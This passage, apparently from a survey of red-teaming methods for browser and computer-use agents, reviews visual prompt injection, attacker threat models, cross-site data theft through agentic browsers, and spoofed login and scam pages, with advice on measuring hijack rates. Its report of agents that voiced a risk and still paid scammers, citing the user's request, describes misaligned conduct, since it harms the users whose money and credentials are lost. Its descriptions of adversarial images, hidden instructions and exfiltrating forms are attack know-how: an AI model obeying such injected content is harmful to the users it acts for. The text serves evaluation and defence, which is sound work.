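| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

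The same attack could be reported as 84.5% or 20.3% successful, depending on which stage counts as success. The 20.3% figure combines five models with very different results. Qwen3.5-4B alone accounts for 67 of the 122 completed attacks.

Between the first and second columns, an attack fails if the model's output isn't in the form the harness expects. Aguvis-7B often produced explanations or incomplete commands, and EvoCUA-8B tended to keep inspecting the page without acting. But the harness accounts for only part of the drop. Liu and colleagues describe the first measure as offline, taken under conditions close to those in which they computed the image. In the live test, the image reached the model through a browser, which could crop, compress or slightly move it. Some attacks probably failed because the model received slightly different pixels.

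An action can still fail on the computer after the harness accepts it. The agent may type into the wrong window, enter commands in the wrong order or lack the necessary permission. These failures protect the user only by accident, and a more competent agent might avoid them. UI-TARS had already shown the same weakness in VPI-Bench, where a 7-billion-parameter version attempted the attacker's goal in 78.95% of Amazon cases and 70% of Messenger cases but never completed it. It lacked the skill to finish the attacks and, according to Cao and colleagues, also struggled with ordinary tasks. But model size alone doesn't determine how many attacks are completed, since the larger Qwen model completed far fewer than the smaller one.

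In one successful attack, the agent opened the terminal, entered the attacker's command and then went back to the user's task of installing a program. A tester who checked only whether the agent had finished that task would have missed the hijack.

The user's tasks may have made the attack easier. All four required the agent to open a terminal and write something harmless, so the attacker's command was close to what the agent already had to do. *AgentHijack* therefore doesn't show how often the same images would make an agent open a terminal during an unrelated task, such as buying glasses.

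### One image on a trusted page

Most attackers can't alter a whole page on a site like Amazon, but some can upload a product photo or buy an advert. Wang, Bloch and colleagues, in *WebInject*, had altered pixels across the whole rendered page. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, confined the attacker to one region of about 300 by 300 pixels, such as an advertising slot or a merchant's own image. The rest of the page, including its code and buttons, stayed unchanged.

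Dai and colleagues took 163 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks and screenshots from real websites. In one example, the user wants to add the series *The Wire* to a watchlist, and the attacker wants the agent to click a button in an advert instead. The researchers used an image generator to blend their changes into natural-looking content, and made the finest changes in dark areas, where people notice them less. Computing the changes took about an hour per image and required access to the model's parameters.

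The main target was SeeAct, a web agent that first describes the next action in words and then matches the description to an element of the page. On four open models, the attack produced the wrong description in 95.0% to 98.3% of cases. After the matching step, it still succeeded in more than 90% of cases on three of the models and in 70.2% on Llama 3.2. The success rate of Dai and colleagues' own version of WebInject fell much more on one model, Phi-4, from 81.6% to 17.2%. They had no access to the original code and left out the part that handles different monitors, so the comparison may be unfair to WebInject.

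These percentages are more comparable to the second column of the *AgentHijack* table than to the third, because Dai and colleagues tested saved screenshots and counted the actions SeeAct proposed. They did not measure whether a live site would have responded as the attacker wanted. They also used only one screenshot resolution and acknowledge that the attack works less well at others.

Dai and colleagues tested whether people would notice the images by showing 30 participants pairs of screenshots, one with a *MIRAGE* image and one with another attack, and asking which looked malicious. Participants picked *MIRAGE* in 22 of 300 choices according to the paper's table, though the number in the text is 8. The other screenshots mostly contained obvious injected text, a pop-up or noise over the whole page. The study shows that *MIRAGE* is less conspicuous than these attacks, but not that a shopper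 would fail to notice anything odd about it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the alterations can be visible on plain, light backgrounds.

### Pages that change between visits

Many agents choose from a numbered list of the links and buttons on a page. An attacker may compute an image that makes the model answer "click 3", but if the site reorders its products, number 3 can be someone else's listing. The attack then fails even though the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

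Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, retested three earlier attacks and counted an attempt as successful only if the browser carried out a click on the attacker's element. The best attack had an average success rate of 17.4%. Han and colleagues had to adapt the attacks to this goal, and one was designed to steal what users type into forms, so the low rates are weak evidence of how well each attack works for its original purpose. They also warn that the rates don't show that the agents are robust.

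Han and colleagues' own attack, WebMirage, accounts for products changing places and for how the harness reads the model's answer. It averaged 91.9% over four agent configurations, on 2,250 tasks from 13 public websites and a test shop. This result comes from page arrangements that they had also used when computing the images, which favours the attacker.

In a test that ran from the first request to the completed purchase or booking, SeeAct chose the attacker's listing in 90.0% of cases and finished the transaction in 86.9%. Most of the other attacks failed because of page-loading errors, pop-ups or login requirements. The drop of 3.1 percentage points between choosing and finishing is far smaller than the one in *AgentHijack*, probably because buying the wrong product takes the same steps as buying the right one. An attacker who wants the agent to run a terminal command has to make it take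 steps it would not otherwise take, and it can fail at each of them.

### Attacks on models the attacker doesn't have

Dai and colleagues tested how well their images transfer between models by computing each image on one model and trying it on another. In six such pairs, the images succeeded in 8.4% to 14.6% of cases. Those computed on LLaVA, an open model, succeeded in 8.4% of cases against GPT-5.4 and 13.2% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

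They also put plain written instructions in the same region of the page. Two versions averaged 8.9% and 9.7% over the same six target models, against 10.5% for the computed images. So without the target's parameters, an attacker did about as well with a written sentence as with an image that took an hour to compute. The computed image was still harder for a person to spot, which may help an attacker when the user is watching.

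*AgentHijack* has no comparable result, because Liu and colleagues tested each image only on the model they had computed it for. Han and colleagues report that WebMirage carries over to models they had not used in the computation. The low rates in *MIRAGE* may therefore be due to its method and the small space it had, and shouldn't be taken as a limit on all computed images.

*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) describes an attack that adapts an image to a model without access to its internals. It succeeded in more than 82% of cases on the open model Qwen3.6-27B and more than 47% on GPT-5.5, even though the user's request was unrelated to the attacker's goal. The images also had some success on other commercial models. Keeping a model's parameters secret prevents attackers from using them to calculate an image directly, but attackers who can keep trying images on the model may still find one that works.

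### Showing that the image caused the hijack

If an agent does what an attacker wanted on a page with a doctored image, the image may not be the reason. The agent might have chosen the product the attacker was promoting anyway, clicked a pop-up only to close it, or read the instruction in the page code. To rule these out, a tester has to run the same user task on several versions of the page.

| Version of the page | What a high rate there would mean |
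|---|---|
| Image removed | The agent often takes the action without any attack |
| Harmless image of the same size in the same place | Any image there distracts or attracts the agent |
| Instruction in the page code only | The agent doesn't need to see the instruction |
| Instruction in the image only | The agent reads it from the screenshot |

Suppose an agent is hijacked in 40 of 100 runs when the instruction is both on the screen and in the page's code, in 38 when it is only in the code, and in 3 when it is only in an image. The agent is vulnerable to the page's text, and calling the result visual injection would be misleading. For the image-only version, the tester has to draw the words into a picture and leave them out of its file name and description, since the agent may receive both as text. The agent also has to be competent enough for the comparison to be informative. When *It's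 a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* compared channels, its agent completed the user's task in only about a tenth of cases, so it was poorly suited to testing the value of vision.

Testing the page without the image matters more for some attacker goals than for others. An agent asked to buy glasses will almost never copy a bank document into a form of its own accord, so a single such case is strong evidence of an attack. But it might well pick the attacker's glasses without being attacked. Han and colleagues therefore kept only tasks in which the agent had chosen a different item on the unaltered page, so every success they counted is a change of choice. But models can answer differently each time, and some agents might have switched on a second visit to the unaltered page. Several runs of each task on the unaltered page would show how often that happens, and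 the tester could subtract that rate from the attack's success rate.

A tester who uses computed pixels also has to show that those particular alterations cause the effect. Liu and colleagues replaced their images with harmless pieces of ordinary screenshots and with random patterns, and neither reliably produced the target command. They then moved a working image to eight other positions around the original one. It produced the command in 11 of 12 tries in its original position and in none of 96 tries in the others. These results are good evidence that the computed pattern caused the effect. The position test also suggests that an attacker using such an image would have to know exactly where it will appear on the victim's screen.

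## What the attacker is assumed to control

Testers usually build the pages they attack, so they can put an injection anywhere on the screen. A real attacker can only use their own site or the parts of other people's sites that accept content from strangers. Every hijack rate therefore depends on a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker can change, what they know, and how the agent encounters the attack. Two red teams can report very different rates for the same agent because one let the attacker control the whole page while the other allowed only a comment.

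### From a comment to a whole domain

*WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for injection detectors, sorts published attacks by whether the attacker is a user or the owner of the site. Attackers can also buy advertising space or break into a site. The table orders these four types of attacker by how much of the screen they control.

| What the attacker controls | What a red team may put on the screen | What the attacker can't change |
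|---|---|---|
| A comment, message or shared file | Words, and on some sites a link or picture, in the usual place and style | The layout, the buttons and other people's posts |
| An image slot or advertisement | A picture or small self-contained page, usually with a link | Everything outside its borders |
| A compromised page | Anything, including pop-ups and forms, at the real site's address | The rest of the site |
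| A whole domain | Anything, on any number of pages, with different versions for different visitors | The fact that the address is not a trusted site's |

The attacker in RedTeamCUA, by Liao and colleagues, has the least control and can use only forum comments, chat messages and shared files. In WASP, a benchmark for web agents, the attacker similarly uses Reddit posts and issues on the code-hosting service GitLab.

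Like the merchant in *MIRAGE*, an advertiser controls a fixed area of someone else's page. *Prismata* (2026), a system that limits what injected text can make a web agent do, assumes that a well-run site sandboxes its adverts. A sandbox can stop an advert's code from changing the rest of the page, but the agent still sees the advert. The advert can also lead the agent elsewhere, and Dai and colleagues list steering the agent to a malicious destination among the attacker's typical goals.

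A compromised page is probably the hardest of the four to get, because the attacker has to find a security hole in a site that someone else maintains. The attacker also needs the agent less, because a script running on a shop's own page can already read what the user sees there. Hijacking the agent mainly adds access to the user's files and to other sites.

Anyone can register a domain for a small fee. A domain of their own gives attackers the most control and is far easier to obtain than a compromised page on a well-run site, but it lacks visitors.

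Some cases fall between controlling a whole page and only being able to post on it. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a Google Form as a page under the attacker's full control, although Google's template determines much of its appearance and the address is Google's. The paper's benchmark, SOPBench, tests whether an agent that has handled private data on one site will copy it into a page where an attacker asks for it. In the Reddit and GitHub cases, the attacker can only post.

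BrowserOS, an open-source browser agent, copied banking data in 100% of runs on Google Forms, 78% on GitHub and 27% on Reddit when it ran on GPT-5.4. More control seems to help the attacker, but forms are also meant for entering data, and the rates on GitHub and Reddit differed even though the attacker had the same level of control on both. With the older agent SeeAct and the smaller model GPT-5.4-mini, the order was reversed, at 41% on Google Forms and 96% on Reddit. A tester therefore can't assume that an attack from a page the attacker owns will succeed at least as often as one from a comment.

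### The dispute over pop-ups

Liao and colleagues consider pop-ups and full control of a page unrealistic. They argue that real platforms have strict design standards and access controls, so a stranger can't add a banner or a button. They therefore let the attacker add only text, and only where users can normally post. Cao and colleagues also want a realistic test, but they count shop pages, e-mails and pop-up adverts as open to any attacker.

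Liao and colleagues are right about the kinds of sites they copied, since someone who comments on a forum can't normally make a window open over the thread. But their rule excludes things strangers can do on many sites, such as uploading a product photo, and it excludes every site an attacker runs.

Cao and colleagues' premise holds well for e-mail and chat, where anyone who has the user's address can put a message in front of the agent. But 237 of the 306 cases in VPI-Bench use pop-ups on Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News. An Amazon seller fills in a template with text and photos, which cannot produce a pop-up. An advertiser could produce one only if the site sold adverts that cover the page and accepted one asking for, say, a bank document. The rates on these three services are better evidence about a compromised page, or about a copy of the site at the attacker's own address.

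Attackers don't have to follow any platform's design rules on their own domain, so a pop-up there is realistic. Liao and colleagues' objection applies to pop-ups on a platform that someone else controls. An attacker who uses their own domain avoids the objection but loses the platform's visitors and its trusted address.

### How the agent gets to the attacker's page

An attacker-controlled domain can't hijack an agent that never opens it. It can enter the task context in four main ways:

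- The user supplies the link, for example by asking for a summary of an article. The attacker has to attract or deceive the user, and the agent simply does as its user asks.
- An e-mail contains the link. An agent that is working through an inbox may open it if the message seems to require that.
- The agent finds the page through a search. The attacker has to get the page ranked highly for something that users ask agents to look up, as scammers already do to reach people.
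- An injection elsewhere redirects the agent. A comment on a forum, for example, sends it to another address for the rest of the instructions.

A redirect lets an attacker who can only post a comment control the whole screen, by linking the agent to a page the attacker made. The comment has to fit the forum's format and get past its moderators, but the linked page doesn't. Following links is a normal part of browsing, so an agent that would refuse to send out a file might still click.

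As with hidden text, the hijack rate is the share of agents that the attack reaches multiplied by the share of those that obey. A test that starts the agent on the attacker's page measures only the second share. Suppose 5 of every 100 agents that read a forum comment follow its link, and the linked page hijacks 40% of those. The attack hijacks 2 of every 100 agents, but a test of the page alone would give a rate of 40%.

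For most pages, getting the agent to visit is probably harder than writing an injection that works. Attackers can revise their page and test it on their own copy of the agent as often as they like, but they can't test it on a stranger's agent that has no reason to visit. E-mail is an exception, because the attacker can send the injection directly to the user, and an agent that handles the inbox will probably read it.

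Several benchmarks direct the agent to the attacker's page. In VPI-Bench, the user's prompt tells the agent to open a link, or the test program puts the agent on the page before giving it the task. *ceLLMate* (2025), which describes a system for restricting browser agents, points out that WASP's GitLab tasks include the address of the poisoned issue. This is fairly realistic, because a developer might well paste in a link to an issue on a project they already maintain. Supplying the link to an unfamiliar shop, however, assumes that the attacker has already persuaded the user to shop there.

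In RedTeamCUA's end-to-end setting, the agent has to find the injected page on its own. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to reach it in 15 of 50 cases, while the newer Claude Opus 4.6 had no such failures. This setting tests whether an agent can reach a page that the user's task requires, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary task would lead to a poisoned page, because the testers placed the injection on the required page. Better navigation will mean that fewer attacks fail because the agent got lost, but it won't make users' tasks more likely to require a page that an attacker controls.

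The agent may also open the page without paying attention to the injection. In one of WASP's tasks, the user asks the agent to post a fixed comment on an issue. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that the agent can do this without reading the description, which contains the attacker's text. To strengthen the attack, the paper makes the choice of comment depend on what the description says. It also replaces WASP's odd issue title with titles that match the content. The new version is a better test of whether the agent resists an instruction it has read, but it applies only when the user's request requires careful reading.

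### What the attacker knows about the task

Attackers benefit from knowing or guessing the user's request, because an injection works better when it resembles the user's task. In Cao and colleagues' e-mail comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an attempt rate of 96.67% when the task was to reply to messages and 16.67% when it was to summarize them. Both tasks involve reading the messages, so the agent probably saw the injection in both. The reply task may have made the injected request easier to carry out as well as more plausible, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

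The average of the two rates is 56.67%, which matches the attempt rate that Cao and colleagues report for this model on e-mail as a whole. This suggests that each task was used in 10 of the 20 e-mail cases for browser agents. If so, with three runs per case, the model made attempts in 29 of 30 runs for replies and 5 of 30 for summaries. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but 10 cases can't cover many kinds of e-mail or attacker goals.

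The overall figure also depends on how the testers divided the tasks. If a share $r$ of users ask for replies and the rest ask for summaries, the expected attempt rate is

$$96.67\,r + 16.67\,(1 - r) \ \text{per cent}.$$

The same agent and injections would give a rate of about 25% if 10% of the tasks were replies, and about 89% if 90% were. An attacker who sends one message to thousands of people can't choose the mix of tasks those people have set.

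Liao and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the user's request but can guess it from the page. Someone whose agent is reading a thread about installing a program probably wants to install it, so the attacker's comment presents the harmful step as part of the installation. The benchmark includes only cases in which this guess is right, which Liao and colleagues describe as high-risk conditions. The assumption is reasonable for a thread whose purpose is this obvious. But the resulting attack success rates don't apply to a user who wants the same thread summarised, and more specific instructions from the user could also lower them.

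Liao and colleagues' attacker also has to guess what is on the computer. Some injections name a file to delete, such as a contacts list, which a given user may not have. They argue that a test needs a definite target, that many people have files with such names, and that some of their targets are system files found on every computer of that type. They also found that agents' vulnerability varied with the file's name, so testing only one name may give an unrepresentative result.

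*Prismata* assumes a better-informed attacker, who may work out the agent's task through web tracking and write an injection to match. A close match can make the attack harder to recognise. *Prismata* doesn't try to stop attacks that need no more access than the task itself, such as fake reviews when the user wants a well-reviewed product. The agent has to read the reviews, and a fake one can change its choice without telling it to do anything unusual.

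### When an injection on one site reaches another

An attacker may be able to reach more than the content they put on the screen. An ordinary browser limits this reach with the same-origin policy, which stops code from one site from reading or changing what the browser has open from another, unless the other site allows it. For example, if the user has a bank's page in one tab and an attacker's page in the next, the attacker's page can't read the balance.

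An origin is the combination of a protocol (such as http or https), a host name and a port number, which is a part of the address that users rarely see. The same-origin policy also separates a page from a frame, which is a window within the page that displays content from elsewhere, often an advert. It doesn't stop users from copying something from one tab and pasting it into another, because they have chosen to do so.

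An agent can copy information from a bank's page to an attacker's page, just as a user can. It reads the first page and types into the second. No script has crossed from one site to the other, so the browser's check for that doesn't apply.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner, computer scientists at the University of Washington, looked for this weakness in seven browsers with AI agents. They ran the tests by hand in January and February 2026. In their basic attack, the user visits an attacker's page that contains a frame from another site and asks the agent to summarise the page. The agent reads both the page and the frame. An injection gets it to enter the summary in a form on the attacker's page, and the form submits itself.

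Four of the agents read frames from other sites and could also type into pages: ChatGPT Atlas in its Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, and Perplexity's Comet. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the data theft only on Atlas. The other three met the conditions for it, but their models refused the researchers' simple injections. Roesner and Kohlbrenner didn't try to write sophisticated ones because they were studying what the browser would prevent if an injection succeeded, and these four would have prevented very little. Their study therefore reveals a lot about the browsers' design but doesn't measure a hijack rate. OpenAI declined their report, saying it lacked a complete prompt-injection attack.

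The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox didn't read frames and couldn't act on pages. Edge's Copilot could read several tabs from different sites without asking, but it couldn't type what it found into an attacker's form. It also couldn't fill in forms for its users, which made it less convenient.

The basic attack is limited in practice because sites with private data usually refuse to load in another site's frame or to show the user as logged in there. Roesner and Kohlbrenner worry more about the reverse, in which a malicious advert sits inside a page with private data, and they got this to work on Atlas as well. An attacker who had bought one advertising slot could use the agent to read the page around it, which the same-origin policy is supposed to prevent. A threat model that assumes the attacker controls only a small part of the page may therefore understate the possible damage.

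Some agents also remember earlier pages, so a single visit to an attacker's domain can affect what they do later. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a fake bank page with a false phone number. The agent may recognise the page as fake at the time, but give out the number weeks later when the user asks how to call the bank. The attack needs no injected instruction. Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed that several agents drew on earlier pages in their answers, but didn't test the phone-number case.

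*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, demonstrates data theft in unnamed products and recommends that developers extend the same-origin policy to agents. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) recounts a demonstration by Brave in which Comet, asked only to summarise a page, fetched one-time passwords from the user's e-mail.

SOPBench measures how often such attacks succeed. Wang and colleagues tested Atlas with GPT-5.5 and found that it copied private data from one site into another in 29 of 30 runs on attacker-owned Google Forms and 20 of 30 on Reddit pages with a planted comment or post. Each total covers ten kinds of private page with three runs each, too few to give a reliable rate for any one kind. The test also assumes that the user sends the agent to the attacker's page after having it handle private data. This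 order helps the attacker because the data is still in the agent's history.

When Wang and colleagues removed the injections from these pages, they saw no copying between sites. But in a separate test, BrowserOS copied private data in every run without any attack. The private page was in a frame on another page, and the user asked for a summary of the whole outer page, written in a text box on that page. An attacker who owns the outer page and can predict that request may not need an injection.

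Wang and colleagues also built a safeguard for BrowserOS that records where each piece of data came from and asks the user for approval before the agent writes it on a different site. In their tests, it stopped all unauthorised copying. In real use, it depends on the user reading the prompt before clicking "Approve", and Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite research in which people who saw many such prompts stopped paying attention to them.

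## Spoofed login pages and look-alike sites

A spoofed login page can collect a user's password without containing any instructions for the agent. The user asks the agent to log in to the bank, and the agent reaches a copy of the sign-in page at another address and types the password there. Phishing has worked on people the same way for decades. An agent that follows only its user's instructions is no safer, because the user did ask it to log in.

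*WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* (2026) argues that earlier research on AI browsers studied only injections and overlooked web scams designed to trick humans. It reports that these scams become reproducible threats when an agent operates the browser.

### Hijack or mistaken identity

A hijacked agent pursues the attacker's goal. An agent that enters a password on a look-alike page with no injected instructions is still doing what its user asked, and is wrong only about whose page it is on. Testers should record this as a mistake of identification, separately from hijacks, but treat the loss as equally serious because the attacker still gets the password. The two failures also need different defenses. Training a model to ignore instructions on web pages can't help when a page has none, and checking addresses can't stop an injection on a genuine site. The literature doesn't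 always separate the two. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), a paper on social engineering of web agents, describes attackers who "inject deceptive cues".

A spoofed login page may also contain hidden text that identifies it as the official site. If an agent logs in, it may have relied on that text or on the logo alone. A tester can find out by removing the text and running the test again. If the agent logs in on both versions, it misidentified the page without needing the text. If it logs in only when the text is present, the injection caused the misidentification, and the case counts as both an injection and a misidentification.

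A genuine page can also link to an imitation. A comment on a real forum might say that readers must verify their accounts and link to a copy of the login page. If the user only asked for a summary of the thread, an agent that follows the link to log in has already adopted the attacker's goal, even if it then recognises the copy and stops. If the user asked the agent to deal with account notices, following the link is part of the job, and the agent's mistake is trusting the copied page.

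| Case | Page to compare it with | What a difference in behaviour would show |
|---|---|---|
| Pure imitation | The genuine login page at its own address | The agent can tell them apart |
| Imitation with hidden text vouching for it | The same imitation without the text | The text influenced the agent |
| Genuine page linking to an imitation | The same page linking to the genuine login page | The agent checks where a link has led |

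Some published attacks combine these cases. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cloned web pages and added a pop-up presenting login as required to continue, without the attacker knowing the user's task. The pop-up led to a login page that the researchers also controlled. On average, the agent gave away sensitive information in 86% of attacks. The pop-up is an injection because it adds a step the user never requested, although genuine sites show very similar notices.

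In a task from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), the user tells the agent to open an e-mail, follow the link, and fill in the verification form from a text file. The form is on a fake tax-refund site. An agent that complies has not been hijacked, because it did exactly what its user asked, but it has failed to check the site on behalf of a user who wasn't checking it.

### Guardio's tests of Comet

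*Scamlexity*, by the security firm Guardio, describes three tests of Perplexity's Comet browser, two using imitations and one using a prompt injection. In the first, Guardio had an AI website builder make a fake Walmart shop from a single prompt, then asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs Comet refused or asked the user to finish the checkout, but in others it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking.

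For the second test, the testers sent an e-mail from a new ProtonMail account, posing as an investment manager at Wells Fargo. It linked to a real phishing page that had been online for several days. Comet marked the message as a task from the bank, opened the link, prompted the user to enter their credentials and helped fill in the form. Moonlock's *AI browsers are clueless about phishing and scams, study finds* (2025) describes Comet as giving away passwords, but in Guardio's own report, which Moonlock dates to 20 August, the user still took part in the last step. A checker that looked only for the agent typing a password might therefore record the run as safe, even though the agent had brought its user to the fake page and treated it as genuine.

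The third test used a fake captcha, a puzzle that sites use to keep out bots, with hidden text beside it. According to the text, an AI could solve this captcha by clicking a button. Comet clicked the button, which downloaded a harmless file.

Guardio, which sells protection against scams, does not say how many times it ran any of the tests, so they show that old scams could work on Comet but not how often. According to The Hacker News (2026), Guardio later used Comet's running commentary to refine a phishing scam until it worked on the browser, which took under four minutes.

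### Agents that notice the scam and carry on

Agents often fall for scams that their underlying models can recognise when asked. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam sites and 53 genuine ones, then tested agents built on six recent models. The agents completed the scam's final step, such as a payment, in from 11% of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When asked whether each site was a scam, the same models identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had deceived them.

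In 220 of the 492 runs in which an agent was deceived, the agent had mentioned a specific risk on that site before going ahead. One agent questioned a rental deposit that was payable to a private owner and, according to the site, would not count towards the rent, but then paid it. Agents that voiced a concern and continued usually cited the user's request as their reason, and some treated a spending limit as approval of unexpected fees. This error concerns what the user has authorised rather than who runs the site. Wu and colleagues caution that the direct question used different instructions, so a correct answer to it doesn't prove the agent had recognised the same risk during the task.

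These agents were also most careful on login pages. They went ahead in 28% of scams that asked for a payment and 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. A good result on spoofed login pages is therefore weak evidence that an agent will avoid fake shops.

Older models did much worse at protecting data. In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) gave four models a user's personal details and sent them to 91 fake sites. The agents submitted highly sensitive data, such as a social security number, in 72.7% of sessions. A prompt to stop and consider whether the site was safe reduced this to 49.4%. Even with that prompt, agents that had called the site suspicious submitted such data in 35.9% of sessions. 1Password, a password manager company, reports that a leading model took a password from the vault and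 typed it into a fake login page ten seconds after being asked to check the inbox.

A tester should log any suspicion the agent expresses, since it helps explain the failure, but give no credit for it if the agent sends the data anyway. A one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams cut deception by 24 percentage points on the three models Wu and colleagues tried it on, but also lowered completion on genuine sites by 3 points.

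### Two live campaigns and 26 models

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) examines two look-alike sites that the security company found on the open web. Both contained text written for AI agents.

One site posed as documentation for a Python software library. Its operators packed it with keywords so that it ranked highly in searches for that library. Its structured data described a $3 developer licence as the way to fix an error about a missing key, and included a link for paying by card. Off-screen text repeated the demand. Visitors could also pay in cryptocurrency, after which the site generated a fake key. Human visitors saw the payment options too, so the scam targeted developers as well as their agents. The operators had ten GitHub repositories linking to similar sites.

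The other site copied DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used DeBank's name with the ending ".auction". Hidden text instructed language models to treat this address as the authoritative one and rank it first for searches such as the DeBank login. The site's structured data listed the real debank.com as the publisher. The attack only requires the agent to give this address to a user who asks where to log in, because the user will then enter the credentials on the fake site.

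To test the first site, Zscaler built an agent with a web browser and a payment tool, in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit. Four of 26 models (15%) paid: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler doesn't state how many times it ran each model, so the 15% is not a hijack rate. The missing spending limit probably made little difference, since few users would set one below $3.

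For the DeBank copy, Zscaler removed the payment tool, supplied the content of the pages, and asked the models which addresses they would trust.

| What the models received | Models that rated the fake site legitimate |
|---|---|
| The fake site, with the official DeBank site as context | None |
| The fake site and other web sources, without the official address | GPT-5.4 |
| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

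A model that has the official site as a reference can compare the two addresses, and nothing the attacker writes on the fake page changes the result. Without the reference, the model has to judge by the page's design and claims, all of which the attacker chose. Zscaler's conclusion that a known-good reference helps is very likely true, but one failure in 26 against none is too small a difference to establish it. The two models that failed each did so in only one of the two conditions without the reference, which looks more like unsteady judgement than a fixed weakness. Without results for the same page with its hidden text removed, it is also unclear whether the injection or the imitation convinced them.

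An AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), describes the campaigns as causing financial losses, but Zscaler's evidence doesn't establish this. Zscaler documented agent payments only in its own sandbox. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler suspects it came from earlier scams.

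Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026), in *CredLeakBench*, offer better evidence that giving agents the official domain for comparison helps. They asked agents to log in on fake pages and measured how often account data reached the attacker. When GPT-5-mini was given the official domain and told to compare it with the page's domain, its leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and it completed more genuine logins. Five of the seven models tested improved on both measures. The domain and the instruction were given together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

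### Building a spoofed-login test

Guardio used a live phishing page, which made the test realistic, but anything entered there goes to criminals, and nobody can repeat the test once the page disappears. Ahmed and colleagues invented 15 services and ran everything on the test computer. They used domain names that internet standards reserve for testing and documentation, so no mistake by the agent could send data to a real site.

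The credentials are made up, like the bank details in the shopping example, and they count as leaked if they reach the server, whatever the agent says. Testers still have to decide whether typing them into the form also counts. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* counts data entered in the form, while Ahmed and colleagues count data submitted. A script on an attacker's page can send each character as the agent types it, so counting entered data is safer.

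The agent also needs to be able to see the page's address. A screenshot of the whole desktop normally includes the browser's address bar, but if the screenshot shows only the page, the harness has to supply the address as text. In *ScamWorld*, hiding the address raised deception by only 2 percentage points. But Wu and colleagues had made sure that every scam site showed some other warning sign before the final step, which meant adding one to about half of the sites, whereas on an exact copy of a login page the address may be the only clue.

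This probably explains much of the gap between the two benchmarks for GPT-5.6 Luna, which fell for 6% of the credential-phishing cases in *ScamWorld* and leaked data in 49.9% of the cases in *CredLeakBench* where the user had asked it to log in. In *CredLeakBench*, the sign of a spoof is usually in the address or the connection, and at least half of the cases don't supply the official domain. Because the services are fictional, a model can't use memory to check whether a bank's address ends in ".com" or ".net". An agent could have avoided some of those leaks only by refusing to log in.

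Leak rates also depend on what counts as a fake page. Ahmed and colleagues count a login at the correct address as a leak if the connection is unencrypted. Others on the network could read the password, but nobody has spoofed the site. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked data in 90.6% of these cases, compared with 9.4% of those with a misspelled address. Unencrypted connections make up an eighth of the phishing cases, so they account for about 11 percentage points of the model's 31.2% leak rate.

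Each fake page needs a matching legitimate page, because otherwise an agent that never logs in would get a perfect score. Ahmed and colleagues pair every phishing case with a legitimate one and report the share of legitimate cases in which the agent submitted nothing. When the user asked for a login, Opus 4.8 submitted nothing in 6.6% of legitimate cases. When the user only asked it to sort an inbox containing an account notice, its leak rate fell to 1.8%, but it submitted nothing in 88.3% of legitimate cases. Ahmed and colleagues call this false refusal, which seems harsh, since an agent can reasonably sort an inbox and leave the login to the user.

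The best outcome is for the agent to avoid the fake page and complete the task on the real one. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 672 phishing messages about real matters that needed attention, with the official address available in the agent's records or in an older e-mail. The best model, GPT-5-mini, logged in safely at the right address in 27.7% of cases. Opus 4.8 leaked nothing but never reached the real site.

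### When the trusted site is a copy as well

In many test suites, the genuine site paired with a spoofed one is itself an imitation. *DoomArena* (2025), a framework for attacking agents, ran its web tests on WebArena's clone of Reddit and on a made-up shop. Testers often host such clones on their own machines, at a numeric address or a name like "localhost". An agent that checks addresses well would see Reddit's design at an address that isn't Reddit's and could reasonably conclude that the page is phishing. *CredLeakBench* includes a numeric address among its eight signs of a fake site.

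An agent that checks web addresses may refuse a test's stand-in for Reddit before it meets the attack. The tester then records no hijack and a failed task, so the agent looks secure but useless, even though it would have opened the real Reddit. An agent that ignores addresses completes more tasks, so ranking agents by task completion would reward the habit that makes spoofed login pages work.

There is little sign that this distorts results much today. In *ScamWorld*, agents completed between 94% and 100% of tasks on the rebuilt genuine sites. But the problem should grow if developers train agents to check addresses more strictly. A new model could then score worse on an old benchmark because it is safer.

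Telling the agent that all addresses in the test are trustworthy would make it accept the clone, but it might also stop the agent from checking addresses, which is the behavior a spoofed-login test is meant to measure. It is better to make the real site's name lead to the clone inside the isolated network, with a security certificate that the test computer accepts. The agent then sees the address a user would see, and only the spoofed page has a wrong one. For a fictional service, the tester can give the agent the official address in advance, as a saved login would. Either way, the agent should first do the user's task with no attack present. If it refuses then too, the tester should discard the case instead of counting it as an attack resisted.

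## Building the test and deciding what counts as a hijack

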